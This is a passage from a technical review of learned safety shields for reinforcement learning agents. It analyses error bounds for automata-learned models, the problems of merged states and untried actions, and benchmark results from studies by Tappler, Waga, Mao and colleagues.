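The first sum is the error made in this step, and its size is at most $d$ because $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The second sum is an average of later errors, so its size is at most $D_{k-1}$. Taking the best action on both sides cannot increase the difference. Hence $D_k\le d+D_{k-1}$, which gives $D_k\le kd$. The same steps show that the safety value of an action over $h$ steps is off by at most $hd$.

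The shield allows an action if its learned safety value is at least $\lambda$ times the learned optimum. The true value can be $hd$ lower than the learned one, and the learned optimum can be $hd$ lower than the true one, so

$$val(s,a,h)\;\ge\;\lambda\cdot optval(s,h)-(1+\lambda)\,h\,d.$$

Tappler and colleagues use $h=2$ and $\lambda=0.95$. If some action is perfectly safe and $d=0.05$, the bound is $0.95-1.95\times0.1=0.755$. A designer who asks for a risk of at most 5% over two steps is therefore guaranteed only a risk below 24.5%. Even $d=0.05$ requires a lot of data, because an action with two possible outcomes needs 1,060 visits in each state, as calculated earlier.

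The true value of an allowed action can come close to the bound. If the model underestimates the best action by 0.05 at each of two steps, the learned optimum is $0.95^2=0.9025$ and the shield's threshold drops to 0.857. An action whose learned value just meets that threshold can have a true value of 0.767 if the model overestimates it by 0.05 at each step.

But a learner that counts real transitions would not make the first of these errors. If its states are right, a perfectly safe action never leads to a fall in the log, so its learned value is exactly 1. The only remaining error is overrating the risky action, and the bound improves to $\lambda-hd=0.85$. The designer can compute the learned optimum from the model, so this sharper bound needs no extra information.

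Errors in the other direction block useful actions. The true safety value of a blocked action is at most $\lambda\cdot optval(s,h)+(1+\lambda)hd$. This bound is above 1 in the example, so it does not rule out blocking a perfectly harmless action.

Other work on shielding uses the same reasoning in reverse. To estimate the risk over $H$ steps to within $\epsilon$, *RECREG* (2026) and *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) both require a model whose error per step is at most $\epsilon/H$. The proof in *RECREG* relates this requirement to the simulation lemma, a standard bound on the difference between a policy's value in a model and its value in the real system.

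The data needed therefore grows with the square of the horizon. The review's demonstration with a drone in the wind used 20 steps, and at $d=0.05$ the error bound for that horizon is 1, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total error at 0.05, $d$ must be 0.0025, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 424,000 visits per state and action. Shortening the horizon saves data, but the shield then detects one-way ramps too late.

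### Merged states and relative thresholds

The derivation compares $P(s,a)$ with $\hat P(s,a)$ for the same state $s$, but no such pair exists once IOAlergia has merged two different states. The merge isn't visible in the counts. In the log with 900 dry and 10 wet attempts, the merged edge has 910 attempts, so Hoeffding's inequality seems to bound the error in its learned risk by 0.054 at 99% confidence. But the learned risk is 0.023 and the true risk on the wet edge is 0.30, so the error there is about five times that bound. More attempts on the dry edge would narrow the interval without reducing the error on the wet edge.

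The bound holds if we compare traces instead of states. Let $d$ be the largest difference, over all traces and actions, between the true distribution of the next observation and the model's. The same induction then works, because the learned MDP assigns one state to each trace. For the robot, $d$ is at least 0.277, so with $h=1$ the bound for the wet edge is at most $0.95-0.277=0.673$, just under the true value of 0.70. A designer can't use this bound, because it requires knowing $d$ and the designer can see only the merged counts.

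The other gap would remain even if $d$ were zero. The bound is relative to $optval$, so it does not guarantee a fixed minimum level of safety. Where the best action has a safety value of 0.60, the example's settings guarantee 0.375. The bound also does not cover a whole run, because the risks of successive steps add up, as they do for the robot that keeps crossing dry edges.

Heck and colleagues prove that a shield using the ratio rule of Jansen and colleagues can let the agent make a series of choices that no safe policy could have made. For every $\delta$ and every limit on the total risk, both strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which this happens. Their proof uses an exact model, so more data would not help.

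### Actions and observations that the log does not contain

The three treatments of untried actions described earlier rest on different assumptions:

| Treatment | Assumption about an untried action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safe sink (Waga and colleagues) | The run is safe from then on | Allowed, unless another recorded response to it leads to a violation |
| Self-loop (Tappler and colleagues, during training) | The state does not change | Always allowed |
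| Unsafe sink (Tappler and colleagues, after training) | The run violates the specification | Blocked wherever a tried action has some chance of staying safe |

Waga and colleagues define the sink as safe whatever the state of the safety automaton, and every step from the sink leads back to it. So after one unrecorded step, the shield allows every action until the episode ends, including actions it would have blocked if it could still follow the run. Early in training, when the tree has few merged nodes, runs leave the recorded part quickly. The abstraction theorem does not apply there, because a model with missing transitions is not an abstraction.

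Together with a relative threshold, the self-loop can make the shield block a known action in favour of an untried one. In a safe state with an untried action, the model predicts that repeating this action keeps the agent safe forever, so the action's safety value is 1, which is also the optimum. Suppose a robot stands on a narrow ledge where the one action it has tried has a safety value of 0.90. If this were the only action, it would be the optimum and the shield would allow it. Next to an untried action, it falls below the threshold of 0.95, so the shield blocks it and leaves the robot only the untried one. This may be acceptable during exploration, as the agent has to try things to learn, but the designer should expect the shield to push the agent towards untried actions in states where the known options are bad.

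With the unsafe sink, the model doesn't have to be right about untried actions, but the sink doesn't protect against wrong merges, because an action tried in one member of a merged state counts as tried in all of them. For example, if the log contains "go" only from the dry edge, and IOAlergia has merged the wet edge into it, "go" counts as tried on both.

The relative threshold also makes the unsafe sink ineffective in states where the agent has tried no action. Every action there has safety value 0, so the optimum is 0, no value lies below $0.95\times 0$, and the shield allows every action. Such states can arise when an observation appears in the log only at the end of runs. With $h=2$ the shield avoids entering them where it has a better option, but a slip can still move the agent into one.

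The pseudocode of Tappler and colleagues also does not cover one case that can arise while the shield is running. After each step, it moves the shield to the successor whose label matches the new observation, but it has no rule for when no successor matches. This happens when the environment returns an observation that the log never contained after that action. An outcome with a probability of 0.02 is absent from about half of all logs that contain 34 attempts at the action.

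Self-loops make the case common. If the robot has never tried "right" from the floor, the model predicts that "right" returns "floor". The sensor returns "edge", and the model has no successor with that label. An implementation has several ways out:

- Stay in the old state. The shield would then apply the rules for the floor to a robot standing at an edge.
- Allow everything until the episode ends, as the safe sink does.
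- Jump to a state with the right label. If there are several, such as the dry and the wet edge, the cautious version allows only what is allowed in all of them.
- Hand control to a fixed manoeuvre such as braking, the fallback that the review by Könighofer and colleagues suggests for states without a safe action.

None of the theorems above covers the rest of such a run. The conditional claim assumes the model has a successor, and the bound $hd$ applies only to states in the model. Brorholt and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the designer knows all possible transitions, an assumption that automata learning is meant to remove.

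### Attaching a confidence to the claim

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how to get from the conditional claim to the confidence claim. The method samples every action in every state of a simulator and puts a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact confidence interval for a proportion, around each transition probability. If each of the $\psi$ intervals misses the true probability with probability at most $\tau$, then all of them contain the true probabilities with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$. The shield then assumes that an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. When all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the adversary could have picked those values, so an agent that is safe against the adversary is also safe in the environment.

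If the model learned from the robot's log has separate states for the two edges, it has four states and four actions, and so 64 conceivable transitions. For 95% confidence overall, each interval can have an error probability of 0.05/64. With 18 falls in 900 attempts, the risk on the dry edge is at most about 0.041. With 3 falls in 10 attempts, the risk on the wet edge is between 0.015 and 0.82. A shield that compares the upper ends of these intervals with a limit of 0.05 correctly allows the dry edge and blocks the wet one.

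The method also limits the risk of the whole run. The agent starts with a violation budget, say 0.10, and each action has to leave enough of it for the worst case. If no other action can cause a fall, the robot is certain to be allowed to cross two dry edges, because two crossings at a risk of 0.041 each have a combined risk of 0.080, and three would have 0.118. If the true risk of 0.02 were known exactly, the robot could cross five.

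The paper proves that its shield allows every policy that is safe against the adversary. This is compatible with the proof by Heck and colleagues that no probabilistic shield can be both safe and minimally interfering, because the shield with a budget gets more information from the agent. In their example with the coin toss and the two rooms, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. The shield with a budget requires the agent to divide its budget between the rooms before the toss, and that division is binding. An agent can take the risk in the left room by assigning its whole budget there, so the shield doesn't have to guess what the agent would have done in the other room.

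In experiments with a media-streaming task, a gridworld and a version of Pacman, the interval shields met the required safety level. Shields computed from plain estimates often missed it with small or moderate amounts of data, though they often gave good rewards. Safety was measured over 15 evaluation episodes per configuration and three random seeds, which is a small sample for estimating a probability. With very little data, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, and the method returned none. Returning no shield is sensible when the data are insufficient, and learning with IOAlergia has no equivalent.

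The confidence claim contains two probabilities. In the robot's case, the data are misleading with probability at most 0.05, and if they are not, a run ends in a fall with probability at most 0.10. The overall probability of a fall is therefore at most 0.15.

The claim also depends on knowing the graph or a minimum transition probability, which a log cannot supply because, as the paper points out, no number of samples proves that a transition is impossible. If the minimum is 0.02, the robot must try "back" from an edge 389 times, ending on the floor every time, before the designer may conclude that the action never leads anywhere else. If the minimum is 0.001, it needs 7,844 attempts.

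Above all, the method requires the true states to be known. If IOAlergia has merged the two edges, the merged state has 21 falls in 910 attempts, and the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.044. The shield then allows both edges with a stated confidence of 95%, although the risk of falling on the wet edge is 0.30. Intervals computed this way on a learned automaton would therefore not justify their stated confidence. A sound version would need a bound on the probability of a wrong merge, which IOAlergia's test does not give.

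### Why random tests do not cover the shielded agent

A designer who cannot prove the model correct can test it on random sequences. If the model predicts a few hundred of them correctly, Angluin's rule, described earlier, gives high confidence that it errs on at most 1% of such sequences. This bound does not cover the sequences the agent produces, because they are not random.

If no sequence is more than $C$ times as likely under the agent as under the tests, the agent's error rate is at most $C$ times the tested rate. In the ten-step corridor described earlier, one random test in 1,024 reaches the pit. An agent that walks to the end in every run always produces this sequence, so $C$ is 1,024 and a tested error rate of 1% gives no useful bound on the agent's error rate. For a 1% bound on the agent's error rate, the tested rate would have to be about one in 100,000, and the rule would require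 some 378,000 tests of the first hypothesis. Each further step in the sequence doubles the number of tests, or quadruples it if there are four actions instead of two.

A shield makes the mismatch worse because it selects for underestimates of risk. Suppose 100 edges each have a true risk of 0.10, and the learner estimates each risk from 20 attempts. A shield with a limit of 0.05 should block them all. But each edge has a 39% chance of producing at most one fall in 20 attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.05 or less, so the shield allows about 39 of them. On those edges, the model's average risk is 0.034, while the agent's actual risk is 0.10. The estimates are right on average over all 100 edges, so a random test would find nothing wrong, but the agent crosses only the edges whose risk the model underestimates.

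The agent may also observe more than the shield does. In the gridworlds of Tappler and colleagues, the agent observes its coordinates but the shield does not. Suppose the robot's edges are wet in one run out of 20, the robot has a camera that shows the weather, and the shield's sensor returns only "edge". During random exploration, the risk of "go" at the first edge averages 0.034, and the shield correctly allows it. If the reward is higher in wet weather, the trained robot may learn to cross only then, with a risk of 0.30. The model was accurate for the robot that produced the data, and unlimited data from that robot would not have changed it. The version of the error bound for traces also fails here, because the distribution after a trace now depends on how the agent uses its extra information.

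For this reason, some published guarantees depend on the agent's behaviour. The sample condition in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers only the actions that the current policy takes with non-negligible probability, so it must be checked again for each new policy. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) fits its model to runs of the final policy, derives a safety bound for that policy, and warns that the bound may not hold while the agent is still learning. A shield is supposed to work for any agent, including one that changes during training, so the model has to be accurate in every state the shield lets the agent reach, even those it rarely visits. This is why the interval method samples every state and action separately.

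A designer can easily test the shield together with one fixed agent. If the agent completes 299 independent runs without a violation, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its runs end in one, without assuming anything about the model. This conclusion no longer applies after the agent's next training update, because the new policy may take paths that none of the 299 runs contained.

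## Experiments on the accuracy of learned models

Researchers test learning algorithms on models they already know, because the error of a learned model cannot be measured when the environment is unknown. They simulate a known model, give the learner only the actions and observations, and compare the learned model with the original. Some studies compare the number of states or compute a distance between the two models. Others calculate the same quantity in both, such as the highest probability of reaching a goal within 12 steps. The known models are small, and the largest MDP has about 2,000 states.

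### A slot machine whose labels identify its states

Mao and colleagues introduced IOAlergia in 2012 and tested it on their simulated slot machine, which has three reels of five symbols each and games of 4, 6, 8 or 10 spins. The true models have 437, 867, 1,297 and 1,727 states. A simulated player who picked actions at random produced the data.

For the shortest game, 5,832 runs gave a model with 436 states, and about 23,000 runs gave one with the correct 437. The longest game needed about 72,000 runs. One pass of the algorithm took about 10 seconds on the smallest data set and 450 seconds on the largest, and the search for the best $\varepsilon$ typically took 14 to 19 passes.

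Mao and colleagues then computed the highest and lowest probability of winning each prize in both models. The errors shrank as the data grew, but the researchers published them only as graphs. They also checked whether both models gave the same best next action in the 125 positions where the player has spun every reel once. With enough data the actions almost always matched, and even with the least data they matched more often than the 25% expected from a random choice.

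This task was easy because each label lists the symbols on the reels and the number of spins so far, which is enough to identify the state. IOAlergia therefore could not confuse two states the way it confused the robot's wet and dry edges. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Active model learning of stochastic reactive systems (extended version)* that when every state has its own label, the structure is given and only the probabilities need estimating.

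Mao and colleagues also tested the machine with hidden state, in which two kinds of bar look identical. The learned prize probabilities for whole games were still close to the true ones, but the learned probability of a third bar after two was in some cases too low for either kind of bar. A shield judges one action in one state, so it depends on probabilities like that of the third bar.

### L\* and IOAlergia on the same amount of data

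In their 2019 paper on L\* for MDPs, Tappler and colleagues compared the sampling version of L\* with IOAlergia on two gridworlds, a consensus protocol and a smaller slot machine. Both learners received about the same number of observations. In the gridworlds, a robot moves between tiles of sand, mud, grass and concrete. It sometimes lands on a neighbouring tile instead of the one it tried to enter, with probability 0.4 when that tile is mud. It observes only the terrain, so many tiles look alike.

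The paper measures the difference between two models with a discounted bisimilarity distance. The distance is 0 if the models behave identically and 1 if their starting states have different labels. A difference that appears only after $k$ steps has weight $0.9^k$.

| Environment | True states | Observations | L\*: states, time, distance | IOAlergia: states, time, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
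| First gridworld | 35 | 3.1 million | 35, 118 s, 0.144 | 21, 21 s, 0.524 |
| Second gridworld | 72 | 3.7 million | 72, 167 s, 0.112 | 31, 15 s, 0.576 |
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 0.54 million | 163, 3,189 s, 0.114 | 94, 3.5 s, 0.448 |
| Slot machine | 109 | 24.3 million | 109, 18,048 s, 0.049 | 97, 519 s, 0.252 |

L\* learned more accurate models in every case but was much slower. Computing time matters less on a real system, where running the traces usually takes longer than the learning. If each trace took 20 milliseconds, the 7.5 million traces for the slot machine would take 42 hours, compared with the five hours L\* needed for its computations.

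The second gridworld shows how much a distance of 0.58 can mean in practice. L\* used 515,950 traces there and IOAlergia 457,927. Tappler and colleagues computed four probabilities in each model, always for the best possible choice of moves:

| Highest probability of reaching the goal | True | L\* | IOAlergia |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 12 steps | 0.671 | 0.680 | 0.017 |
| within 14 steps | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.021 |
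| within 18 steps, avoiding mud | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.020 |
| within 20 steps, avoiding sand | 0.142 | 0.164 | 0.024 |

The largest error of L\* is 0.022. In the model learned by IOAlergia, the robot almost never reaches the goal, probably because the algorithm merged tiles that look alike but lie far apart, so no plan in the model reliably takes the robot to a particular place.

Two details of the set-up are relevant to this result. First, Tappler and colleagues set IOAlergia's $\varepsilon$ to 10,000 divided by the total length of the traces, about 0.003 here, while L\* used a fixed 0.05. The smaller value makes IOAlergia's bound about a third wider, which makes merging more likely. Second, the two learners used different traces, since L\* chooses its own. To see whether this explained the gap, they also ran IOAlergia on the traces that L\* had collected. The resulting models were less accurate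 overall than those IOAlergia learned from random traces.

More data helped L\* more than it helped IOAlergia. On the slot machine, going from 4.8 to 24.3 million observations reduced the distance from 0.163 to 0.049 for L\*, but only from 0.298 to 0.252 for IOAlergia. IOAlergia's estimate of the highest probability that a game lasts at least ten steps got worse with the larger data set, rising from 0.33 to 0.40, while the true value is 0.25. This can happen even if an algorithm converges in the limit.

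### A danger that neither learner found

In the consensus protocol, two processes flip coins to agree on heads or tails. Each action lets one of them take a step. Under the worst possible order of steps, the probability that the first process finishes on heads and the second on tails is 0.107. In both learned models this probability is 0.

Both learned models miss the disagreement because the traces were too short. The protocol takes at least 14 steps to finish, but IOAlergia's traces had 8 observations on average and those of L\* between 5 and 6. Even with the order of steps that makes disagreement most likely, the probability that it happens within 40 steps is only 0.0017. Tappler and colleagues say that L\* found only 163 of the 272 states because many of the others are very unlikely to be reached in a limited number of steps. If a shield had to prevent disagreement, one built from either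 model would allow every action, since no path in the model leads to disagreement.

The average errors hide that both models completely miss the danger of disagreement. Averaged over eight probabilities, the error was 0.066 for L\* and 0.138 for IOAlergia, which makes L\* look about twice as good, but the two models are equally wrong about disagreement. The probability of disagreement within 40 steps has the smallest absolute error of the eight in both models, 0.0017, because the true value is so close to 0.

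### Cheaper active learning, and models that crash

The figures from 2019 overstate what active learning costs now. The conference paper *Active model learning of stochastic reactive systems* improved the algorithm in 2021, and the extended version from 2024 tests it more thoroughly, with averages over 20 repetitions. These are the numbers of traces, with the 2019 figures for comparison:

| Environment | True MDP states | L\* in 2019 | Improved, learning an MDP | Improved, learning a stochastic Mealy machine |
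|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gridworld | 35 | 391,530 | 68,736 | 44,954 |
| Second gridworld | 72 | 515,950 | 199,789 | 113,690 |
| Slot machine | 109 | 1.6 to 7.5 million | 456,243 | 622,285 |
| MQTT (messaging protocol) | 61 | – | 68,964 | 39,904 |
| TCP (internet protocol) | 151 | – | 98,333 | 54,514 |
| Bluetooth device | 156 | – | 94,525 | 35,605 |

Stochastic Mealy machines often need fewer states than MDPs. The second gridworld, for example, needs 42 states instead of 72. Whether they also take fewer traces to learn depends on the environment. When the environment was a randomly generated stochastic Mealy machine with ten states, learning a stochastic Mealy machine took 19,000 traces, while learning an MDP took 398,000. When the environment was a random MDP, learning a stochastic Mealy machine usually took more traces than learning an MDP, up to 73% more. A designer does not know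 in advance which type of model will take fewer traces.

In the second gridworld, the improved MDP learner needed less data than the older version but was less accurate. It estimated the probability of reaching the goal without touching sand at 0.214, while the older version estimated 0.164 and the true value is 0.142. If sand were the hazard, the improved learner's model would overstate the probability of reaching the goal safely by about half. The stochastic Mealy machine gave an estimate of 0.148 with the fewest traces of the three.

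The three protocol models come closest to what a shield needs. Muškardin and colleagues took deterministic models learned in earlier work and gave randomly chosen transitions a small chance of leading to a "crash" state instead. They then compared the highest probability of a crash within a given number of steps in the learned and true models. For the Bluetooth model, the two values stayed close up to 20 steps. However, a crash has its own label, so a single occurrence distinguishes it from normal behaviour. The robot's wet edge is harder to find because it looks like the dry one until the robot falls.

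The 2024 paper also gives designers a measure they can use without knowing the true model, which is the share of rows in the observation table that are compatible with only one representative. On the second gridworld and the MQTT model, the errors were close to zero once this share reached about 80%. The learner can monitor the share and stop when it no longer rises. But a rising share only shows that the learner can distinguish the traces it has seen, and in the consensus protocol the problem was the states it had never seen.

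### Other learners and recent benchmarks

*Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) adapts a different type of learner, the Baum-Welch algorithm, to MDPs. The classic version starts with a model of fixed size and repeatedly adjusts its probabilities to make the recorded data more likely. This does not solve the problem of unseen dangers either, because making the recorded data as likely as possible leaves no probability for outcomes that never occurred.

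Benchmarks in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) show a similar gap between active and passive learning in deterministic systems. The paper tests RPNI, L\* and neural networks on a large set of automata. On the 22 benchmarks from "lilydemo23" to "ltl2dba_E" in its list, RPNI was fully accurate on five and below 50% on sixteen. RPNI had 5,000 to 30,000 samples per benchmark, and on all but one benchmark this was more than L\* used. On "ltl2dba_E", L\* reached 100% with 1,912 samples, while RPNI reached 68% with 5,000. The neural networks used 1.8 to 8.1 million samples each and were fully accurate on only six of the 22. These results fit the theory of RPNI, which needs particular runs in the log and gains little from many others.

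Learned models can also have too many states. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) applies automata learning to records of what software agents did. Alergia, the version of IOAlergia for systems without actions, overestimated the number of states by a factor of one to six. Without examples of forbidden sequences, EDSM merged everything into a single state that accepts any sequence, while RPNI left trees of 1,000 to 100,000 states almost unmerged. The RPNI result probably reflects that particular implementation, since RPNI's rule allows any merge that the data do not contradict.

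For a shield, a model with too many states is usually safer than one with too few. If a model has three copies of the wet edge, each copy's risk estimate is rougher because it uses only a third of the wet-edge data, but none of the estimates includes attempts on the dry edge. IOAlergia's gridworld models had too few states, so each estimate mixed tiles with different risks.

Where no true model exists, researchers can only test the learned model on further traces. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) tests its method, MELA, this way on an intrusion-detection system and an aircraft autopilot. Seven of the nine automata for the intrusion-detection system predicted the test traces without error. For the autopilot, the three automata learned from ascents reached 100% accuracy and the three learned from descents reached 87%. MELA's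 automata were on average 42% more accurate than those built with abstractions chosen by experts, and about half the size. This suggests that choosing the observation function by hand can cause large errors. The studies with known models cannot reveal these errors, because their designers chose the observations together with the model.

### The errors that matter to a shield

An error that matters a lot for a shield can add little to the distance between models. Suppose every run has ten steps, and the last one is fatal with probability 0.32. A model that leaves out the fatal outcome but is otherwise correct has a distance of $0.32\times0.9^{10}\approx0.11$ from the truth, which is the distance L\* achieved in the second gridworld. The other figures for that gridworld make it unlikely that the model learned by L\* has such an error, but the distance alone does not rule it out.

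The direction of an error matters too. Suppose the true risk of the robot crossing the wet edge is 0.07 and the shield's limit is 0.05. If the learned model overestimates the risk as 0.30, an error of 0.23, the shield still correctly blocks the crossing, but an underestimate of 0.04 makes the shield allow it, although the error is only 0.03.

The worst error is to miss a dangerous transition, and methods that simplify models tend to make it. In the car-alarm experiment of von Berg and Aichernig, one algorithm, which treats rare outputs as noise, learned a perfect model of a fault-free alarm from traces of the faulty one. This model would be useful for understanding how the alarm is supposed to work, but a shield built from it would not take the fault into account.

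A more suitable test would compute one shield from the true model and another from the learned one, then list every action that only the learned model's shield allows, with its risk in the true model. None of the comparisons above does this. The closest is by Mao and colleagues, who checked whether the best next action is the same in both models.

Small models with known answers are good for finding failures. In an environment that met the conditions of its convergence theorem, IOAlergia still merged 72 states into 31 after more than 450,000 random traces, so a designer with a similar environment and a smaller log should not expect a better result. It is harder to generalize from successes, because the number of states does not predict the amount of data needed. For example, IOAlergia recovered 436 of the slot machine's 437 states from 5,832 runs because the labels were informative.

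A designer can still run such a test for a particular application by writing a plausible model of the environment with the hazards they suspect, using the same kind of agent to simulate as many traces as the real log contains, and checking whether the learner finds the hazards. If it misses them, the real log is probably too small. If it finds them, the real log is large enough for an environment like the modeled one.

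## Experiments with learned shields in reinforcement learning

The most direct way to judge a learned model is to build a shield from it and count the accidents of a learning agent that uses the shield. Two studies did this in simulators in 2022. Waga and colleagues tested their cautious variant of RPNI on seven benchmarks, and Tappler and colleagues tested IOAlergia on 24 maps with slippery ground. In both studies, the agent starts without protection, and the shield improves as the log grows. The shielded agents had the fewest accidents on all seven benchmarks in the first study, but the shield helped on only 10 of the 24 maps in the second.

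### Seven benchmarks with an RPNI shield

Waga and colleagues trained agents without a shield, with safe padding and with the RPNI shield, running each method 30 times per benchmark. Safe padding, a method by Hasanbeig and colleagues (2020), also learns a model during training, but it uses the agent's observations directly as the model's states, without merging any. All the agents used standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, and in SideWalk and CarRacing they learned from images. Where the default settings worked badly, the researchers tuned them for learning without a shield, which if anything favours the unshielded agent.

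The table gives the mean number of training episodes in which something undesired happened.

| Benchmark | Undesired event | Training steps | Plain | Safe padding | RPNI shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterTank | Tank empty or full, or valve changed too soon | 500,000 | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 |
| GridWorld | Robot hits a wall or a second robot | 100,000 | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 |
| CliffWalk | Agent steps off a cliff | 200,000 | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 |
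| Taxi | Taxi breaks down after hitting a barrier | 200,000 | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 |
| SelfDrivingCar | Car hits a wall | 200,000 | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 |
| SideWalk | Robot enters the roadway | 100,000 | 374 | 428 | 273 |
| CarRacing | Car leaves the road and keeps spinning | 200,000 | 180 | 141 | 42 |

Shielding reduced the number of undesired episodes relative to plain learning by between 12% (SelfDrivingCar) and more than 99% (Taxi). The runs varied a lot, but on six of the benchmarks the difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The exception is SideWalk, where the difference of 100 episodes is about as large as its standard error. The standard deviation there was 386 across the plain runs and 314 across the shielded ones.

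Safe padding had more undesired episodes than plain learning on five of the seven benchmarks. Waga and colleagues explain that it counts a state as safe only if every possible action there keeps the agent safe. As a result, it often has no safe action to offer, and the agent explores as if it had no protection.

Some agents still had frequent accidents with the shield. In GridWorld, the shield lowered the rate from one undesired episode every 14 training steps to one every 18, and in SelfDrivingCar from one every 31 to one every 35. The gain was much larger in Taxi, where the rate fell from one breakdown every 23 steps to one about every 5,300.

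### What the shield could observe

The designers chose by hand what each shield observes, which may explain part of the difference between benchmarks. In GridWorld, the shield observes only whether the robot has hit a wall or the other robot. The arena is five tiles by five, so RPNI has to distinguish up to 625 combinations of the two robots' positions using only their recorded moves and collisions. In Taxi, the shield's observation includes the taxi's position and whether it has just hit a barrier, which leaves much less hidden. This fits the slot-machine experiments, in which labels that identified the state made learning easy.

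In SelfDrivingCar, the shield observes the car's heading and position, yet it prevented only 12% of the crashes. Waga and colleagues do not explain this result. One plausible reason is that the observation is coarse. It divides the arena into squares 60 pixels wide, and the car can travel 30 pixels in a training step, so one car may be one step from the wall while another, in the same square with roughly the same heading, is two steps away.

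For SideWalk and CarRacing, the researchers wrote small detectors that read the colours of certain pixels. In CarRacing, for example, the detectors give the shield the car's location (on the road, on the grass or out of the arena) and the shape of the road ahead (curving left, curving right or straight). This works in a simulator with clean colours. Elsewhere, it would first require building a reliable detector, and that detector's errors would enter the log.

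In Taxi and CarRacing, unlike the other benchmarks, the shield enforces a stricter rule than avoiding the failures counted in the table. The taxi's shield forbids hitting barriers at all, although only some hits break the taxi. The racing shield forbids staying off the road for consecutive steps, which tends to come before a spin. The learner can therefore learn from bumps and detours without a breakdown or spin each time. This is a good design wherever such warning signs exist, but the table then omits some of the unsafe events needed for learning. The 38 breakdowns in Taxi do not include the bumps used to learn where the barriers are.

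### How much a correct shield would have prevented

Neither 2022 study compared its learned shield with one built from the true model. For two of the seven benchmarks, the result of that comparison can be derived from theory. One is the water tank, which Waga and colleagues took from Alshiekh and colleagues, whose shield for it provably prevents every violation if the model is correct. Training with that shield would therefore have produced no undesired episodes, compared with 177 for the learned shield and 1,884 for the unshielded agent. The learned shield thus prevented about nine tenths of the undesired episodes that a shield built from the true model would have prevented.

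Nothing in CliffWalk is random, so a correct shield would also have prevented every fall. With the learned shield, the agent fell in 478 episodes. The agent has 48 possible positions and four moves, or 192 combinations, so it must have repeated some falls many times. A much simpler program that records each combination that led to a fall and forbids it from then on would have allowed at most 192 falls, and in practice far fewer, because most moves don't lead to the cliff.

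The learned shield did worse than this because it didn't observe the position. It observed only whether each move was harmless, caused a fall or reached the goal, and had to infer the position from the moves. This is a fair test of automata learning, but a designer who already has the position should give it to the shield.

The simulators also left out much of what makes real environments hard. Waga and colleagues fixed the random seed in CarRacing, so the agent drove the same course in every episode, and they made the curves gentler. They limited SideWalk to ten random seeds. The CarRacing results therefore do not show whether a shield learned on one course would recognise a dangerous curve on another.

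### The trained agents and the running time

Waga and colleagues tested the agent for 30 episodes every 10,000 training steps. At the end of each run, they kept the version with the highest mean reward and recorded the share of its test episodes that had no undesired behaviour.

| Benchmark | Mean reward, plain | Mean reward, shield | Safe episodes, plain | Safe episodes, shield | Extra time with shield |
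|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterTank | 918.9 | 921.8 | 100% | 100% | 70 min |
| GridWorld | 0.37 | 0.07 | 80% | 73% | 73 min |
| CliffWalk | −69.1 | −65.9 | 100% | 100% | 8 min |
| Taxi | −147.6 | −92.9 | 57% | 100% | 5 min |
| SelfDrivingCar | 28.8 | 29.8 | 100% | 100% | 154 min |
| SideWalk | 0.93 | 0.67 | 93% | 89% | 94 min |
| CarRacing | 375.5 | 622.1 | 100% | 100% | 81 min |

They conclude that the shield usually improves the resulting controller. The mean reward was higher with the shield on five benchmarks, but the difference from plain learning exceeds twice its standard error only in CarRacing. The shielded agents did worse in GridWorld and SideWalk, by about twice the standard error in each case. Most of the differences are small enough to be chance.

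The clearest improvement is in the safety of the trained taxi. With the shield, it got through every test episode without breaking down, compared with 57% for the plain agent. In GridWorld, the trained agent was slightly less safe with the shield than without it. The difference is small, but it matters because designers use shields for safety. Waga and colleagues attribute the losses in GridWorld and SideWalk to generalisation, which can lead the shield to block useful actions along with dangerous ones. They consider the loss acceptable given how many undesired episodes the shield prevented, though in GridWorld it prevented only a fifth.

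The shield's extra training time comes mainly from computing the set of safe actions, and RPNI's search for states to merge adds to it. In SelfDrivingCar, training took 14 minutes without the shield and 168 minutes with it. In CarRacing, where the simulation is slow, the shield added 64% to the training time, and safe padding took even longer. These times are for simulated training. On a physical system, where 200,000 one-second steps would take more than two days, an extra two and a half hours of computing would matter little.

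### The loop of exploring, learning and rebuilding

The method of Tappler and colleagues allows chance in the environment without anyone having to record it as a move. Their agent uses tabular Q-learning, which stores one number for each pair of state and action. The number estimates the total future reward after that action, with later rewards counting for less, and the agent corrects these estimates a little after every step.

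Training starts with an empty log, a model with a single state in which no action changes anything, and a shield that allows everything. It then repeats three steps 30 times:

1. **Explore.** The agent trains for 1,000 episodes of at most 200 steps. The program follows the run in the learned model, and the agent chooses among the actions that the shield allows there. It usually takes the one with the highest number in its table and sometimes a random one.
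2. **Learn.** The program strips the rewards from all the traces collected since the start, replaces each state with its safety-relevant observation, and passes the result to IOAlergia, which learns a new model from scratch.
3. **Rebuild.** A tool for probabilistic model checking computes the safety values of all actions in the new model. The new shield replaces the old one.

The shield observes only the terrain and any neighbouring pits, so it can learn from a fall on one tile about distant tiles that look the same. The agent's table uses the coordinates, so the agent has to learn about each tile separately.

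The shield applies to random steps as well as chosen ones, which matters because the agent explores a lot. At first it takes a random step 40% of the time. This share shrinks by 0.01% of its current value after each episode, reaching about 15% after 10,000 episodes and 2% after 30,000.

### Twenty-four slippery maps

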